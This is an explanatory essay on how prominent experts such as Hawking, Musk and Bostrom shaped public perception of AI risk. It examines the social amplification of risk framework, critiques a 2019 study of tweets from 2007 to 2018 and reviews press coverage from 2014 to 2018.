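# Expert Voices in the News and Public Perception of AI Risk: What Social Media Shows

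## What it means for experts to move public concern

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the possibility that AI systems will do serious harm, from accidents and lost jobs to existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future). Well-known scientists, company founders and AI researchers have warned about it in public for more than a decade, the news media have reported their warnings, and many people now tell pollsters that AI worries them. Which of these caused which is much less clear. Two researchers who analysed tweets from 2007 to 2018 concluded that experts, rather than actual disasters, had changed the public's perception of AI risk. But people may have been uneasy about intelligent machines long before experts warned about them, a new product may have alarmed experts and the public at the same time, or editors already planning frightening stories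 may have looked for experts to quote.

### Attention, reach and concern

Arguments about whether experts move public concern go wrong quickly when they treat measures of attention, reach and concern as interchangeable. Attention is how much people talk about a subject or look it up, and researchers measure it by counting posts, searches or articles. Reach is how often a platform displayed a message, which is what a post's view count measures. Someone who scrolls past a post three times may add three views, and a view doesn't show that the person read the post or believed it. Concern is how worried people say they are, and researchers measure it by surveying a sample of people. It is close to risk perception, which is how likely and how serious people judge a danger to be, whatever its true size.

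A clip of a robot falling downstairs can get ten million views without frightening anyone, and people can worry for years about something they never post about. Even when news coverage does change opinions, they may not rise and fall with the coverage. Frewer, Miles and Marsh tracked opinion on genetically modified food after worrying but unpublished research set off a burst of news stories. According to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently*, people saw more risk and less benefit in the food while coverage was high. Their sense of risk fell as coverage declined, but they continued to see less benefit for at least a year, a change that a count of articles alone would have missed.

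A prominent expert is anyone the news presents as an authority on AI, even if AI is not their field. The definition is deliberately broad, so it includes a cosmologist or the head of a car company if reporters treat their opinions on AI as authoritative.

### How people amplify a risk

Social amplification of risk is the theory that people and institutions strengthen or weaken a risk signal as they pass it on. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues proposed it in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) to explain why events that technical specialists rate as minor sometimes set off huge reactions. One of their main examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the whole nuclear industry faced stricter rules and more public opposition afterwards.

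The first step is a signal, a piece of information about a danger that people get from their own experience or from someone else. In the late 1980s, Swiss authorities recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a prestigious cheese, because of bacterial contamination and ordered it incinerated.

The signal then reaches amplifiers, which are the people, outlets and platforms that pass on a risk signal and change its strength or meaning. The 1988 list includes scientists, public agencies, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders and circles of friends. Each selects only a fraction of the information it receives, interprets it and sends on a new message. Kasperson and colleagues thought four features of the information mattered most: its volume, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what images its words call up. A message from an independent scientist or a group of Nobel laureates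 may get attention solely because of who sent it, and a prestigious source can make up for thin content for a while.

Audiences rely on mental shortcuts, check their impressions against those of friends and co-workers, and ask what an event suggests about future danger. A small reactor accident can cause great alarm if it suggests that nobody is in control, while a train crash that kills many people can change little because people think they understand trains. Kasperson and colleagues expected events such as a regulator or company official resigning on grounds of conscience to cause similar alarm, because the public may infer that managers are hiding the danger.

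The risk perception then has consequences of its own, called secondary effects. Rival French cheesemakers at first celebrated the Swiss recall, but worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, which hurt every producer, including the French. For a technology such as AI, secondary effects might be new laws, new institutes or a loss of trust, and people react to those too, which starts another round. The theory does not require a signal to grow, though. Kasperson and colleagues pointed to radon gas in homes and smoking as serious hazards that the public had largely disregarded.

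AI differs from the classic cases, in which specialists judged a danger small and the public took fright. With existential risk from AI, some specialists raised the alarm themselves, others dispute it, and no past catastrophe of that kind exists to settle the matter. The theory can accommodate this, since it counts scientists among the amplifiers. It predicts that when experts argue in public, people become less sure that anyone understands the hazard, and those who already fear it are likely to become more concerned. A sceptic who rebuts a warning may therefore add to the worry. Researchers have begun to apply the theory to generative AI, which produces text and images. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* describes coverage that swings between celebration and caution, sending conflicting signals.

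A theory that accommodates so much is hard to prove wrong. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, call it a framework and not a theory. They report the complaint that it can't be tested and only describes episodes after the fact, and they reply that a framework can organise evidence and suggest hypotheses without predicting anything. They also concede that researchers have put more work into measuring coverage than into finding out how coverage changes perception, which is the gap that matters here. *It was like the Titanic*, a blog post from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, objects that the metaphor of amplification confuses a risk that gets more attention with one that is more dangerous, and that it comes with no benchmark. Counting how often Twitter users write "Zika" cannot show how many mentions are too many. This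 is a problem for anyone who wants to call fear of AI exaggerated. It matters much less for the question of whether people became more worried and why, which can be answered without deciding how worried they ought to be.

### Four possible relations

The framework leaves the cause open, because experts, reporters and readers can all influence one another. Expert warnings and public concern could be related in at least four ways, and each should leave different evidence.

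If expert warnings move public concern, concern should rise after a warning and not before it, and it should rise more among people who encountered the warning than among similar people who did not. Without that comparison group, a rise after a warning is weak evidence, because other events could have caused it. The cleanest comparison is one in which chance decides who gets the warning, or when.

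King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, tested the effect of news coverage on public discussion by running experiments with 48 mostly small American outlets. In each of 35 experiments, two to five outlets prepared articles on one subject, and the researchers randomly chose which of two similar weeks the articles would run in. In the chosen weeks, Twitter users wrote on average 13,166 more posts about the broad policy area, equal to about 63% of one ordinary day's volume. The effect had faded to roughly nothing by the sixth day. Because the week was chosen at random, the public's existing mood could not have produced the difference, so this is strong evidence that the press can cause public attention. The study does not show whether experts in particular have this effect, and AI was not among its eleven policy areas.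 The balance of opinion in the posts also shifted by 2.3 percentage points towards that of the articles, but the researchers left open whether anyone had changed their mind.

There is some reason to doubt that many people felt differently after hearing the experts. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, run with the large German news site Focus Online, in which more than 15,000 participants saw true or false news stories on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. The choice of story had a large effect on participants' factual beliefs but, at least in the short term, about zero effect on their political attitudes and policy preferences. Worry about AI is neither a factual belief nor a policy preference, so the result does not apply directly. It does suggest that showing people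 heard the experts is not enough to show that their feelings changed.

**Experts may voice concern that already exists.** An earlier trend would be a sign of this. If worry about AI had risen by two points a year for five years before a famous warning, and rose by two points in the year after it, the warning would have had no visible effect. Dormant concern is harder to identify. Kasperson and colleagues argued in 1988 that heavy coverage can mobilise latent fears. When that happens, posts may jump while a poll barely moves, because the warning gave people an occasion to talk about a worry they already had. An analyst who had only the posts would credit the expert with creating the fear.

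Experts and the public react to the same events. For example, a company might release a chatbot that startles everybody, researchers might publish a warning within days, and ordinary users might grow anxious over the following weeks. The release is a confounder, because it happened around the same time as the warning and could explain the anxiety that the warning seems to have caused. One way to check is to list what else happened in those weeks, then look for cases where only one of the two occurred, such as warnings issued in quiet months and startling releases on which no prominent expert commented. If concern rises only around the releases, the warnings probably had little effect.

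Outside events can also hide an expert's effect on public concern. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, sorted 271,854 American news articles about risk from 2000 to 2021 and found that the COVID-19 pandemic reduced coverage of other risks. An expert's warning about AI in the spring of 2020 could have gone unnoticed for reasons unrelated to AI or the expert.

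The press picks the experts who fit its story. Editors choose stories by their newsworthiness, whose usual ingredients, according to Bryce and colleagues, are prominence, conflict, human interest, timeliness, and closeness to the audience. A celebrity scientist who predicts the end of humanity offers several of these, while a specialist who thinks the danger is remote offers hardly any. To test for selection, one can compare the experts reporters quote with a survey of the whole field, and check whether the same people gave the same warning years earlier without getting a headline. Even with selection, the warning may well have made readers more worried, but the editor's choice would deserve much of the credit or blame. Some selection always occurs, because nobody becomes a prominent expert, in the sense used here, until the news presents them as one.

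The four can operate together. An event alarms a researcher, a reporter quotes the most alarming sentence, and the article reaches readers who were already somewhat worried. Their posts then persuade editors to run more such stories. Social scientists call this kind of self-reinforcing spread an availability cascade. In such a case, it makes sense to ask how much each link contributed to the rise in concern.

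### From posts to the public

Researchers who want to know how people felt about AI ten years ago often have no suitable poll, so they turn to social media posts, which are plentiful and have dates. Even counting these posts can mislead. In an invented example, users of a platform write 1,000 posts about AI in one month, and 50 mention a risk. Two years later they write 10,000 in a month, and 400 mention a risk. The number of posts mentioning a risk has grown eightfold, but their share has fallen from 5% to 4%.

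| Invented figures | Earlier month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about AI | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts that mention a risk | 50 | 400 |
| Share that mention a risk | 5% | 4% |

The number of risk posts has grown eightfold, which would look like growing alarm on a chart. But their share of all posts about AI has fallen from 5% to 4%, because posts about AI in general grew slightly faster. Bryce and colleagues make a related criticism of news research, that searching for a single topic can inflate its importance unless the researcher compares it with all the other risk news of the period. The number of authors also matters. If the 50 early posts came from 50 people and the 400 later ones from 40 people who each posted ten times, fewer people were talking about risk at the end than at the start. King, Schneer and White counted authors separately from posts for this reason, and found that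 more people had joined in.

People who post about AI on X, formerly Twitter, may not represent the wider public. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025*, which draws on a survey of 5,022 American adults, found that 21% ever use X, compared with 84% for YouTube and 71% for Facebook. Since the 21% includes even occasional users, the share who post about AI must be much smaller. An unrepresentative sample could still track changes in opinion over time if its bias stayed the same. The experiments with American outlets offer some support for this, since Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and users in different regions all responded to the articles to about the same degree. But that comparison covered only people who were already on Twitter. If engineers join a platform one year and teachers leave the next, the posts will change even if nobody's opinion does.

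Posting about a fear also differs from holding it. People repeat a warning to mock it, to argue with it, to pass on the news or to be seen passing it on. In their 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues cite research that found users promoting themselves in debates about risk, and other work showing that stories that inspire fear, disgust or surprise spread more readily. Ranking algorithms also push some posts up and bury others, so a large view count may reflect the ranking as much as the audience's interest. All of these would make users look more frightened than they are. Posts can also understate concern when people stay silent. Zhang and Cosma, in a study described in the same review, found that Twitter users who worried about misinformation were less inclined to share information about risks.

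## The study of tweets from 2007 to 2018

In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, Neri and Cozman (2019) claim that experts changed the public's perception of AI risk and that disasters did not. They wanted to explain how the public came to see AI as risky, using Twitter posts as evidence. The eleven-page article appeared in *AI & Society* online in November 2019 and in print in 2020. Both researchers were at the University of São Paulo, where Cozman was a professor in the engineering school and directed the Center for Artificial Intelligence. Neri was a postdoctoral researcher with a grant to study how computers might use common sense to resolve ambiguous sentences.

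### What they did and found

Neri and Cozman studied tweets from 2007 to 2018 to find out when and how a significant association between AI and risk appeared in public awareness. They concluded that people mostly saw AI risk as existential risk. This view became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014, and they traced it to experts taking positions in public. In their view, experts rather than disasters were "the real movers of the risk perception of AI so far".

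The study took its idea of existential risk from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoting his phrase "the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life". Bostrom's own definition also includes outcomes other than extinction.

The abstract omits details a reader would need to check the result. It does not give the number of tweets, the search terms or the languages, or describe how the pair sorted tweets into kinds of risk and whom they counted as an expert. The word "significant" is also unclear, since it could mean that the association passed a statistical test or only that it became noticeable.

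The choice of search terms alone can determine the result of a study like this. Searching for "AI" returns many irrelevant tweets, because *ai* is also a common cry of pain in Portuguese. Searching for "artificial intelligence" returns fewer of these, but it over-represents people who write formally, such as journalists and anyone who shares their headlines. Classifying the tweets is just as delicate, because someone who writes "the robots are coming for us lol" may be frightened, bored or quoting a film, and the researcher still has to choose a category.

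Twitter's growth is a smaller concern, even if the finding rested on raw counts rather than shares. Twitter had roughly 290 million monthly users at the end of 2014 and roughly 320 million at the end of 2018, so new users could explain only a small part of any large jump after 2014.

### A risk signal without an accident

Neri and Cozman organised their account around the social amplification of risk, a framework other researchers had already applied to Twitter. They cite Fellenor et al. (2017), who studied tweets about ash dieback, a disease that kills ash trees, and described people and organisations simultaneously taking up, reshaping and passing on information about the risk. On this view, Twitter users are both audience and amplifiers, which suits a study that uses the same tweets to examine how a warning spread and how the public interpreted it.

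Ash dieback, though, is a physical disease that kills trees, and most of the Twitter studies that Neri and Cozman cite also begin with something physical, such as the Fukushima nuclear accident, the Zika virus, or haze. AI had no such starting point. In their account, experts' public statements play that role, and then, as usual, other people amplify the signal, perceptions change, and institutions respond.

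This substitution makes cause much harder to establish. A rise in tweets about reactors can hardly have caused the Fukushima accident, but an expert can choose when to speak, and may do so because a journalist called, a book is about to come out, or people are already talking about AI. When a warning and a burst of tweets fall close together, either might have prompted the other.

The substitution also leaves no independent baseline for measuring amplification. Kasperson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the framework was meant to connect technical assessments of a hazard with the psychological, social and cultural factors that shape how people respond to it. Engineers can estimate the radiation released by a reactor, and a sociologist can then ask why people reacted more strongly than that estimate would suggest. For existential risk from AI, the technical estimate would have to come from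 the same community that issued the warnings.

In *Expert risk perceptions and the social amplification of risk*, Urquhart, Potter and colleagues (2017) examined specialists who deal with invasive tree pests and diseases. They concluded that experts' perceptions of risk develop socially and gradually, and that experts attribute concern to the public as they form their judgements. If AI experts do the same, a scientist might warn about AI partly because he believes the public is worried, or ought to be. Influence would then run in both directions, and a phrase like "the real movers" would describe only half of it. The study was about tree pests and diseases and does not show that AI experts behave this way, but it does make it unsafe to assume that expert opinion comes first.

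### Other risks, and the consequences

Existential risk was the dominant topic, but Neri and Cozman also looked at AI risks unrelated to human extinction, including sex robots. They note that some feminist groups argue such robots would deepen discrimination and stereotypes about women, while conservative religious groups object to the hedonism. A researcher who counts tweets about the danger of sex robots would group these objections together, although the two groups fear different things and would probably want different laws.

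They also cite sources on more familiar worries: a well-known 2013 study of how many jobs computers could take over, calls by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for a ban on autonomous weapons, and material on two failures of automated trading, the sudden fall in American share prices on 6 May 2010 and the erratic trades by the firm Knight in August 2012. The abstract does not give the share of tweets about each kind of risk, so "mostly" existential could mean 55% or 95%. Hardly anyone who linked AI with risk on Twitter had jobs or weapons in mind if the figure was 95%, but nearly half did if it was 55%, and the experts' warnings would then be only part of the explanation.

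Neri and Cozman point out that secondary effects can be good or neutral, although the ones usually listed are harmful, such as liability, insurance costs and lost trust in institutions. Their example for AI is the founding of new companies and institutes. They treat a White House policy initiative as an example of a further effect, in which a perceived risk leads people to demand action from institutions. Their references include the 2016 American government report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, reports by committees of both houses of the British Parliament, and a 2018 bill in Congress to create a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

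Some of this seems a poor fit for a chain of influence that runs from experts through the public to governments. Governments had reasons to study AI that were unrelated to public fear, including economic growth and, as the title of the 2018 bill suggests, military competition. Experts can also brief a minister or testify to a committee without changing public opinion. To show that a report was a secondary effect of public perception, one would want evidence that the people who commissioned it were responding to public worry, such as letters from constituents or polls quoted in the debate.

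The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk dates from 2012, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, from 2014. Both existed before the rise that Neri and Cozman date to the end of 2014. Such institutes employed researchers and gave reporters someone to contact, so they were at least as much a cause of the later attention as an effect of it. This fits the framework, which allows consequences to set off new rounds of amplification. But it makes the experts' statements of late 2014 one stage in a process already under way, and calling them the source is a choice about where to start the account.

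### Does the timing show a cause?

The best reason to believe Neri and Cozman is what people feared, more than when they feared it. People can learn from experience to dislike a call-centre robot or worry about their jobs, but not to fear that machines might exterminate humanity. If that idea became the public's main picture of AI risk, somebody must have supplied it, and prominent experts were voicing it in late 2014, when Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end mankind.

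Film-makers also spread the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. Murderous computers had appeared in films since at least the 1960s, so older films can't by themselves explain a rise that began at the end of 2014, but new ones could. *Ex Machina*, in which a robot manipulates and betrays the people who test her, opened in Britain in January 2015. *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which an AI decides to wipe out humanity, followed in the spring and became one of the most watched films of the year. Both came out just after the quarter that Neri and Cozman identified. A teenager who tweeted about Ultron's plan may well have been linking AI with extinction without any influence from experts.

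Neri later gave fiction a large role in *Risk Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He still describes media and experts as the "backbone" of the amplification of risk, but he starts the history with early stories about robots and continues it through magazines, the film computer HAL and cyberpunk. According to the publisher's summary, Neri traces how comics, television and films converged with public lectures. This account is more plausible than the one in the article, but it is harder to test because a convergence of causes does not show how much each contributed.

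Technology was changing too. In their introduction to the Portuguese-language essay collection *Inteligência Artificial*, Cozman, Plonski and Neri (2021) describe AI before the new millennium as a field full of programs that worked only in narrow settings, and then point to an explosion of computing power. Better products might have led users to talk about AI and experts to worry about it, even if neither group paid much attention to the other. The abstract of the Twitter study mentions no check for films, products or other events.

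The data are also grouped by quarter, which hides the order of events within each three-month period. Suppose a company demonstrates an alarming robot on 3 November, users tweet about it for a week, reporters ask a famous scientist about the tweets, and he comments on 12 November. The quarterly totals would look the same if the scientist had spoken first and prompted the tweets. The reference list also includes a Huffington Post story from May 2014 headlined "Stephen Hawking is terrified of artificial intelligence". If a warning from Hawking was enough to move the public, it is unclear why the change came only after the end of the year. Perhaps the BBC reached more people, or perhaps people notice only after several warnings, but either explanation would need its own evidence.

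The comparison with "actual disasters" is the weakest part of the claim. Testing whether experts or disasters matter more requires a fair number of both. Between 2007 and 2018 there was no AI catastrophe on the scale of a reactor accident, so experts had little competition. There were smaller harms, including the trading failures of 2010 and 2012. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A decent test would compare the number of tweets linking AI with danger in the weeks after each harmful event with the number in the weeks after each famous warning.

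Even that test could undercount reactions to the disasters. Someone angry about the Arizona crash would probably write "Uber" or "self-driving car", while someone repeating Hawking would write "artificial intelligence", the term he and the headline writers used. A search for the technical name would therefore catch a larger share of the reactions to experts than of the reactions to accidents, and existential risk would rank first partly for that reason. Cozman and colleagues noticed the reverse problem, that people confuse AI with anything digital, and they mention news of intelligent air conditioners and even ice cream based on AI. They also describe a society that both marvels at AI's promised gains and is terrified by apocalyptic prospects, but they don't measure either reaction.

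A blogger who reviewed Neri's book, in *Book Review* (2021), objected along similar lines. The reviewer argued that people base their attitudes to risk on their own experience as well as expert opinion, and that scandals such as Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data for political campaigns, had already shown them harm. The reviewer doubted that people seek out experts at all and thought that the public and experts form their perceptions in parallel, with ideas passing most easily between people who are culturally close. The blog post is short and has no data, but the Twitter study would still have to rule out its explanation, because someone who resents Facebook's algorithms has a grievance about AI whether or not they have heard of Hawking.

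The result is also, in a sense, true by construction. When a newspaper reports that a famous scientist fears AI, readers share the article, and each share adds to the count of tweets linking AI with existential risk. If such tweets also rose among people who neither linked to the story nor mentioned the scientist, that would suggest the idea had spread beyond the news item. Otherwise, the data show only that people pass on news about famous people.

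Tweet counts measure attention, but they don't show whether the people tweeting were also worried. *The social amplification and attenuation of COVID-19 risk perception*, a long-run study of tweets about masks, avoids this problem by defining risk perception as a communication process, so what people discuss is part of the perception. That is a reasonable way to study conversation, but under this definition a person can't tweet about a danger without perceiving it, or worry about one without tweeting. The alternative is to ask people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University before and after a talk on the subject by Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The survey measures concern directly, though only among people who chose to attend.

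### What a test of order would add

Neri and Cozman did not trace how the warnings spread, and they write in a note to the article that doing so would require a network analysis. In such an analysis, a researcher records who posted what and when, who retweeted whom, and who follows whom, then traces each post back to the account it probably came from. If users posted 1,000 tweets about killer AI in one day, the researcher might trace 600 to a single interview and 250 to a film trailer, and find no visible source for the remaining 150. This would be much better evidence about the source than a rise in the total. It would still miss anyone who heard the interview on the radio and tweeted about it unprompted by other tweets, which matters in Hawking's case because he gave his warning through the BBC, not a Twitter account.

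A simpler test needs only dates. It compares two daily series: the number of ordinary users who post about danger from AI on day $t$, written $p_t$, and the number of warnings from prominent experts that day, written $e_t$. The analyst then tries to predict today's public posts from both histories:

$$p_t = a + b_1 p_{t-1} + \dots + b_k p_{t-k} + c_1 e_{t-1} + \dots + c_k e_{t-k} + u_t$$

Here $a$ is a constant, $k$ is the number of past days included, and $u_t$ is the part of the day's posts that the equation doesn't predict. The $b$ terms capture momentum, since a busy day on Twitter usually follows another busy day. The $c$ terms matter most. If they are all zero, knowing what experts did earlier doesn't improve the forecast, and the case that experts drive public discussion looks weak. If $c_1$ is 30, each extra warning on Monday goes with 30 more ordinary users posting on Tuesday than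 expected from Monday's public activity.

The analyst then swaps the two series and tries to predict expert warnings from past public posts. Expert warnings might predict public posts and not the reverse, which is the pattern Neri and Cozman would expect. If public posts predict expert warnings, then experts are at least partly following the public. Prediction can also run in both directions. Economists call this a test of Granger causality, after Clive Granger, who devised it, but it can only show that one series helps predict the other, not that it causes it. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Similarly, experts read technical papers and may react to a new AI system within hours, while most people hear about it a week later. Their warnings would then reliably predict public worry even if the public never read them.

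Daily data may also be too coarse, because much of Twitter's reaction to a headline is over by the evening. If experts and users respond on the same day, the equation detects no effect in either direction. Hourly counts would help, but they require the exact time of each warning, including when a newspaper or broadcaster first carried it.

Researchers have run similar time-ordered tests in other fields. *Social Media Sentiment about COVID-19 Vaccination Predicts Vaccine Acceptance* found that the sentiment of social media posts about vaccines predicted how willing Peruvian social media users were to accept one the next day. This design is stronger than the São Paulo one because it tracks the order of events by day and measures an outcome other than more posts. An equivalent study of AI would test whether expert warnings predict worry in daily surveys. Prediction would not establish causation,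 though. In the vaccine study, for example, a news event could have changed sentiment one day and willingness the next.

Comparing people who did and did not receive the warning deals with this better. In an invented example, the share of a famous entrepreneur's Twitter followers who post about danger from AI rises from 1% to 3% in the week after he issues a warning. Among similar users who don't follow him, it rises from 1% to 2.5%. Other events that week, such as a film or a new product, presumably affected both groups, so the entrepreneur's own contribution is about half a percentage point, not two points. This estimate would probably be too low, because some people who don't follow him would have read about his warning elsewhere. It would also be wrong if his followers were already unusually excitable about technology. The best remedy is to randomize the timing, as in the experiments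 with American news outlets, but researchers can't randomize when someone like Hawking gives an interview.

### Citations and newer data

Later writers have tended to cite the article without testing it, and they have drawn more on its framework than on its finding. For instance, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of the reasons people give for dismissing the danger of AI, lists it among works on risk communication and on who fears AI.

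The closest thing to a follow-up is *Balancing risks and benefits* (Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin, 2025), published in the same journal. It combines a traditional survey of 1,013 people, conducted in 2018, with an automated analysis of posts on X, so it covers both what people told researchers and what people posted. Combining the two sources is an improvement, but the study can't settle the older dispute. The survey took place years after the change that Neri and Cozman date to the end of 2014, so it cannot show whether worry rose with the tweets. The study also covers different risks, concentrating on privacy, cybersecurity, trust in how government manages AI and the acceptance of online devices. Its abstract mentions no test of whether experts influenced people's views on any of these.

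Other researchers have moved from Twitter to generative AI. In *Where Risk Travels*, Yao and Xi (2026) surveyed 811 people in mainland China who use generative AI and asked about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. They treat hallucinations as risk signals in their own right. Users can run into one directly, without a famous scientist in between, and this is the sort of lived experience the blogger thought Neri had neglected. Yao and Xi report associations between the sense of risk and people's views of the media and the government, but these don't show which came first. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* used media amplification as one of the conditions of an experiment, so the researchers could control it and did not have to infer its effect from dates.

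None of these researchers repeated the 2007 to 2018 analysis on newer data. A proper repeat would keep the original search terms and sorting rules, so that any difference came from the public and not from the method, and would extend the series past November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. That release would be a hard test for the claim because it was neither an expert warning nor a disaster. If tweets about extinction jumped as soon as people could try the chatbot, before any well-known scientist had commented, product releases would be a third kind of event that moves public discussion, alongside expert warnings and disasters. Such a study would now be harder to do, because Twitter, now X, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023 and copying millions of old posts has become expensive. But X now displays a view count on each post, as it did on the AI researcher Jacob Coxon's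 resignation post of September 2026, so a new study could compare how many views a post received with how many people replied or wrote posts of their own.

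## Hawking, Musk and Gates in the press, 2014 to 2018

By the last quarter of 2014, where Neri and Cozman place the change on Twitter, well-known people had been warning about AI in public for about half a year. The main warnings came in this order:

| Date | Warning | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2014 | Article in the British newspaper *The Independent* | Physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and computer scientist Stuart Russell |
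| July 2014 | The book *Superintelligence* | Philosopher Nick Bostrom |
| August 2014 | Tweet recommending Bostrom's book | Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla |
| October 2014 | Remark about "summoning the demon" | Musk |
| 2 December 2014 | BBC interview | Hawking |
| January 2015 | Open letter on AI research | AI researchers, joined by Hawking and Musk |
| January 2015 | Answer to a question on the website Reddit | Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft |

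The four scientists used the release of *Transcendence*, a film in which a dying researcher uploads his mind to a computer, to warn that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They argued that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects on whether it can be controlled at all. Bostrom made the long-term case in detail in his book. Musk told his followers to read it and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", then in October said that developing AI was like summoning a demon. In December, a reporter asked Hawking about the new software that helped him to communicate, which used a simple form of AI. He praised it, but warned that full AI could end the human race.

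The January letter was much milder. Its signatories asked for research to make AI robust and beneficial and did not mention extinction. Gates wrote a few weeks later that he didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

The warnings continued for three more years and became more varied, as Nerlich (2023) found in the British press in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*. In the summer of 2015, Hawking and more than 1,000 others called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. In July 2017, Musk told an audience that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for civilisation". In February 2018, 26 specialists published a report on the malicious use of AI, which dealt with attacks people might soon carry out rather than machines escaping control.

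### Why Twitter did not react in the spring

Hawking's fame can't explain the delay, since he was as famous in May 2014 as in December.

Hawking's and Musk's choice of words may have mattered. An essay about the short and long term is hard to pass on in a sentence, but Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" fits in a headline. It was also still in use three years later, when Anjana Ahuja of the *Financial Times* wrote about AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself the board game Go. Her October 2017 article opened with Musk's remark and then observed that the demon could certainly play. A researcher counting mentions of Musk's warning would include her article, although a technical result had prompted it.

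But Musk's August tweet was nearly as blunt as his "demon" remark, and it was apparently not enough to draw the same attention, even though he posted it on Twitter. A likelier explanation is that the warnings accumulated until reporters could write about them as a trend. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), published by the World Economic Forum in December, opens with Musk, Hawking and Bostrom's book together and describes the media as "buzzing". In May reporters had one essay to cover, but by December they could write about a group of alarmed famous people, and do so again whenever someone joined them.

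Readers may have taken these statements for independent judgements, but they were only partly independent. Musk was recommending Bostrom's book, and Gates later recommended it too. By early 2015 Bostrom, Hawking, Musk, Russell and Wilczek all sat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded and which organised the January letter. In the terms of the social amplification of risk, Musk and Gates amplified Bostrom's signal at least as much as they sent their own.

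### Experts outside their own field

The sociologist Vassilis Galanos has made the most sustained study of these speakers. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) sets out a chronology of public warnings from 2014 to 2018 and calls the people who gave them "expanding experts". In Galanos's account, their expertise in physics, philosophy or business is undeniable but their knowledge of AI is questionable, and the press treated their authority in one subject as authority in the other. Galanos argues that the interplay between their statements and the press systematically shaped the view of AI as an existential threat, and traces its effect on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. AI specialists were largely absent from the debate.

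For the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists based in Britain and blamed influential figures without technical training for a trend of presenting AI either as the solution to many problems or as the end of humanity. Galanos also describes the links between these figures and the institutes that studied such risks. Bostrom founded one institute and had ties to three others, and Hawking gave a warning at the opening of one of them.

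Some AI specialists did take part in the debate. Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and many leading AI researchers signed the January letter. Specialists also reached politicians. *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a record kept by the APPG for Future Generations, a cross-party group in the British Parliament, lists four speakers at a meeting in July 2017. Two, including Bostrom, came from institutes devoted to extreme risks, and two, Joanna Bryson and Edward Felten, were computer scientists. The chair was Martin Rees, the astronomer who had co-founded the Cambridge risk centre. The debate seems to have included experts, but with a selection tilted towards people concerned with extreme risks. Bryson (2018) also lists testimony she gave to a House of Lords committee, and she complains that Bostrom once spoke after her, so she could not correct two points in his talk.

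The effect on governments is also easy to overstate, since officials can mention Hawking in a policy document without changing what they do. The White House report of October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the fear of superintelligent machines and concludes that it should have little influence on current policy. The European Parliament's resolution on robotics of February 2017 accepts that AI might one day surpass human intellect. But it begins with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague, so recent news coverage was not its only influence.

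In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos describes Hawking and Musk as having "little to no AI programming knowledge". This is a serious objection to a claim about what current programs can do, but a weaker one to a claim about what much more capable machines might do to society in fifty years. Programmers have no track record on that question either, and a philosopher who has spent a decade on it may have thought about it more carefully than they have.

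Specialists also have interests of their own. Many of those Galanos interviewed said hype could harm their research by raising expectations or fears, but admitted they sometimes exaggerated a little to win funding. AI researchers also disagreed with one another, so a newspaper that quoted only them could still have printed either side. Andrew Ng, a leading researcher in machine learning, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, while Russell was arguing the opposite at conferences.

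Boyd (2023), a philosopher who writes about expertise, notes that when people comment outside their own field, non-experts struggle to know whom to trust. He thinks some AI researchers add to the problem by offering conclusions whose reasoning outsiders can't inspect. *Creating certainty where there is none*, by Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, similarly scrutinizes influential technology commentators and, as its title indicates, finds their certainty unwarranted.

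The expert survey most often cited at the time changed meaning as people passed it on. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had received answers from 170 of the roughly 550 researchers they approached. They approached some of them at conferences on the theory of AI or on human-level AI, which attract people interested in the subject. In *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI*, a May 2015 post on the technology site Slashdot, DaveS7 repeated a newspaper's claim that 18% of leading experts believed superintelligence would unleash an existential catastrophe. The 18% was actually the average probability that respondents gave to the worst of five outcomes, which ranged from extremely good to extremely bad. The average among the most-cited researchers was 8%. Galanos (2019), in *AI hype and experts*, a talk given in Edinburgh, says that Bostrom's book rests on "suspicious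 data in terms of expertise", probably referring to this survey.

### Authority or fame

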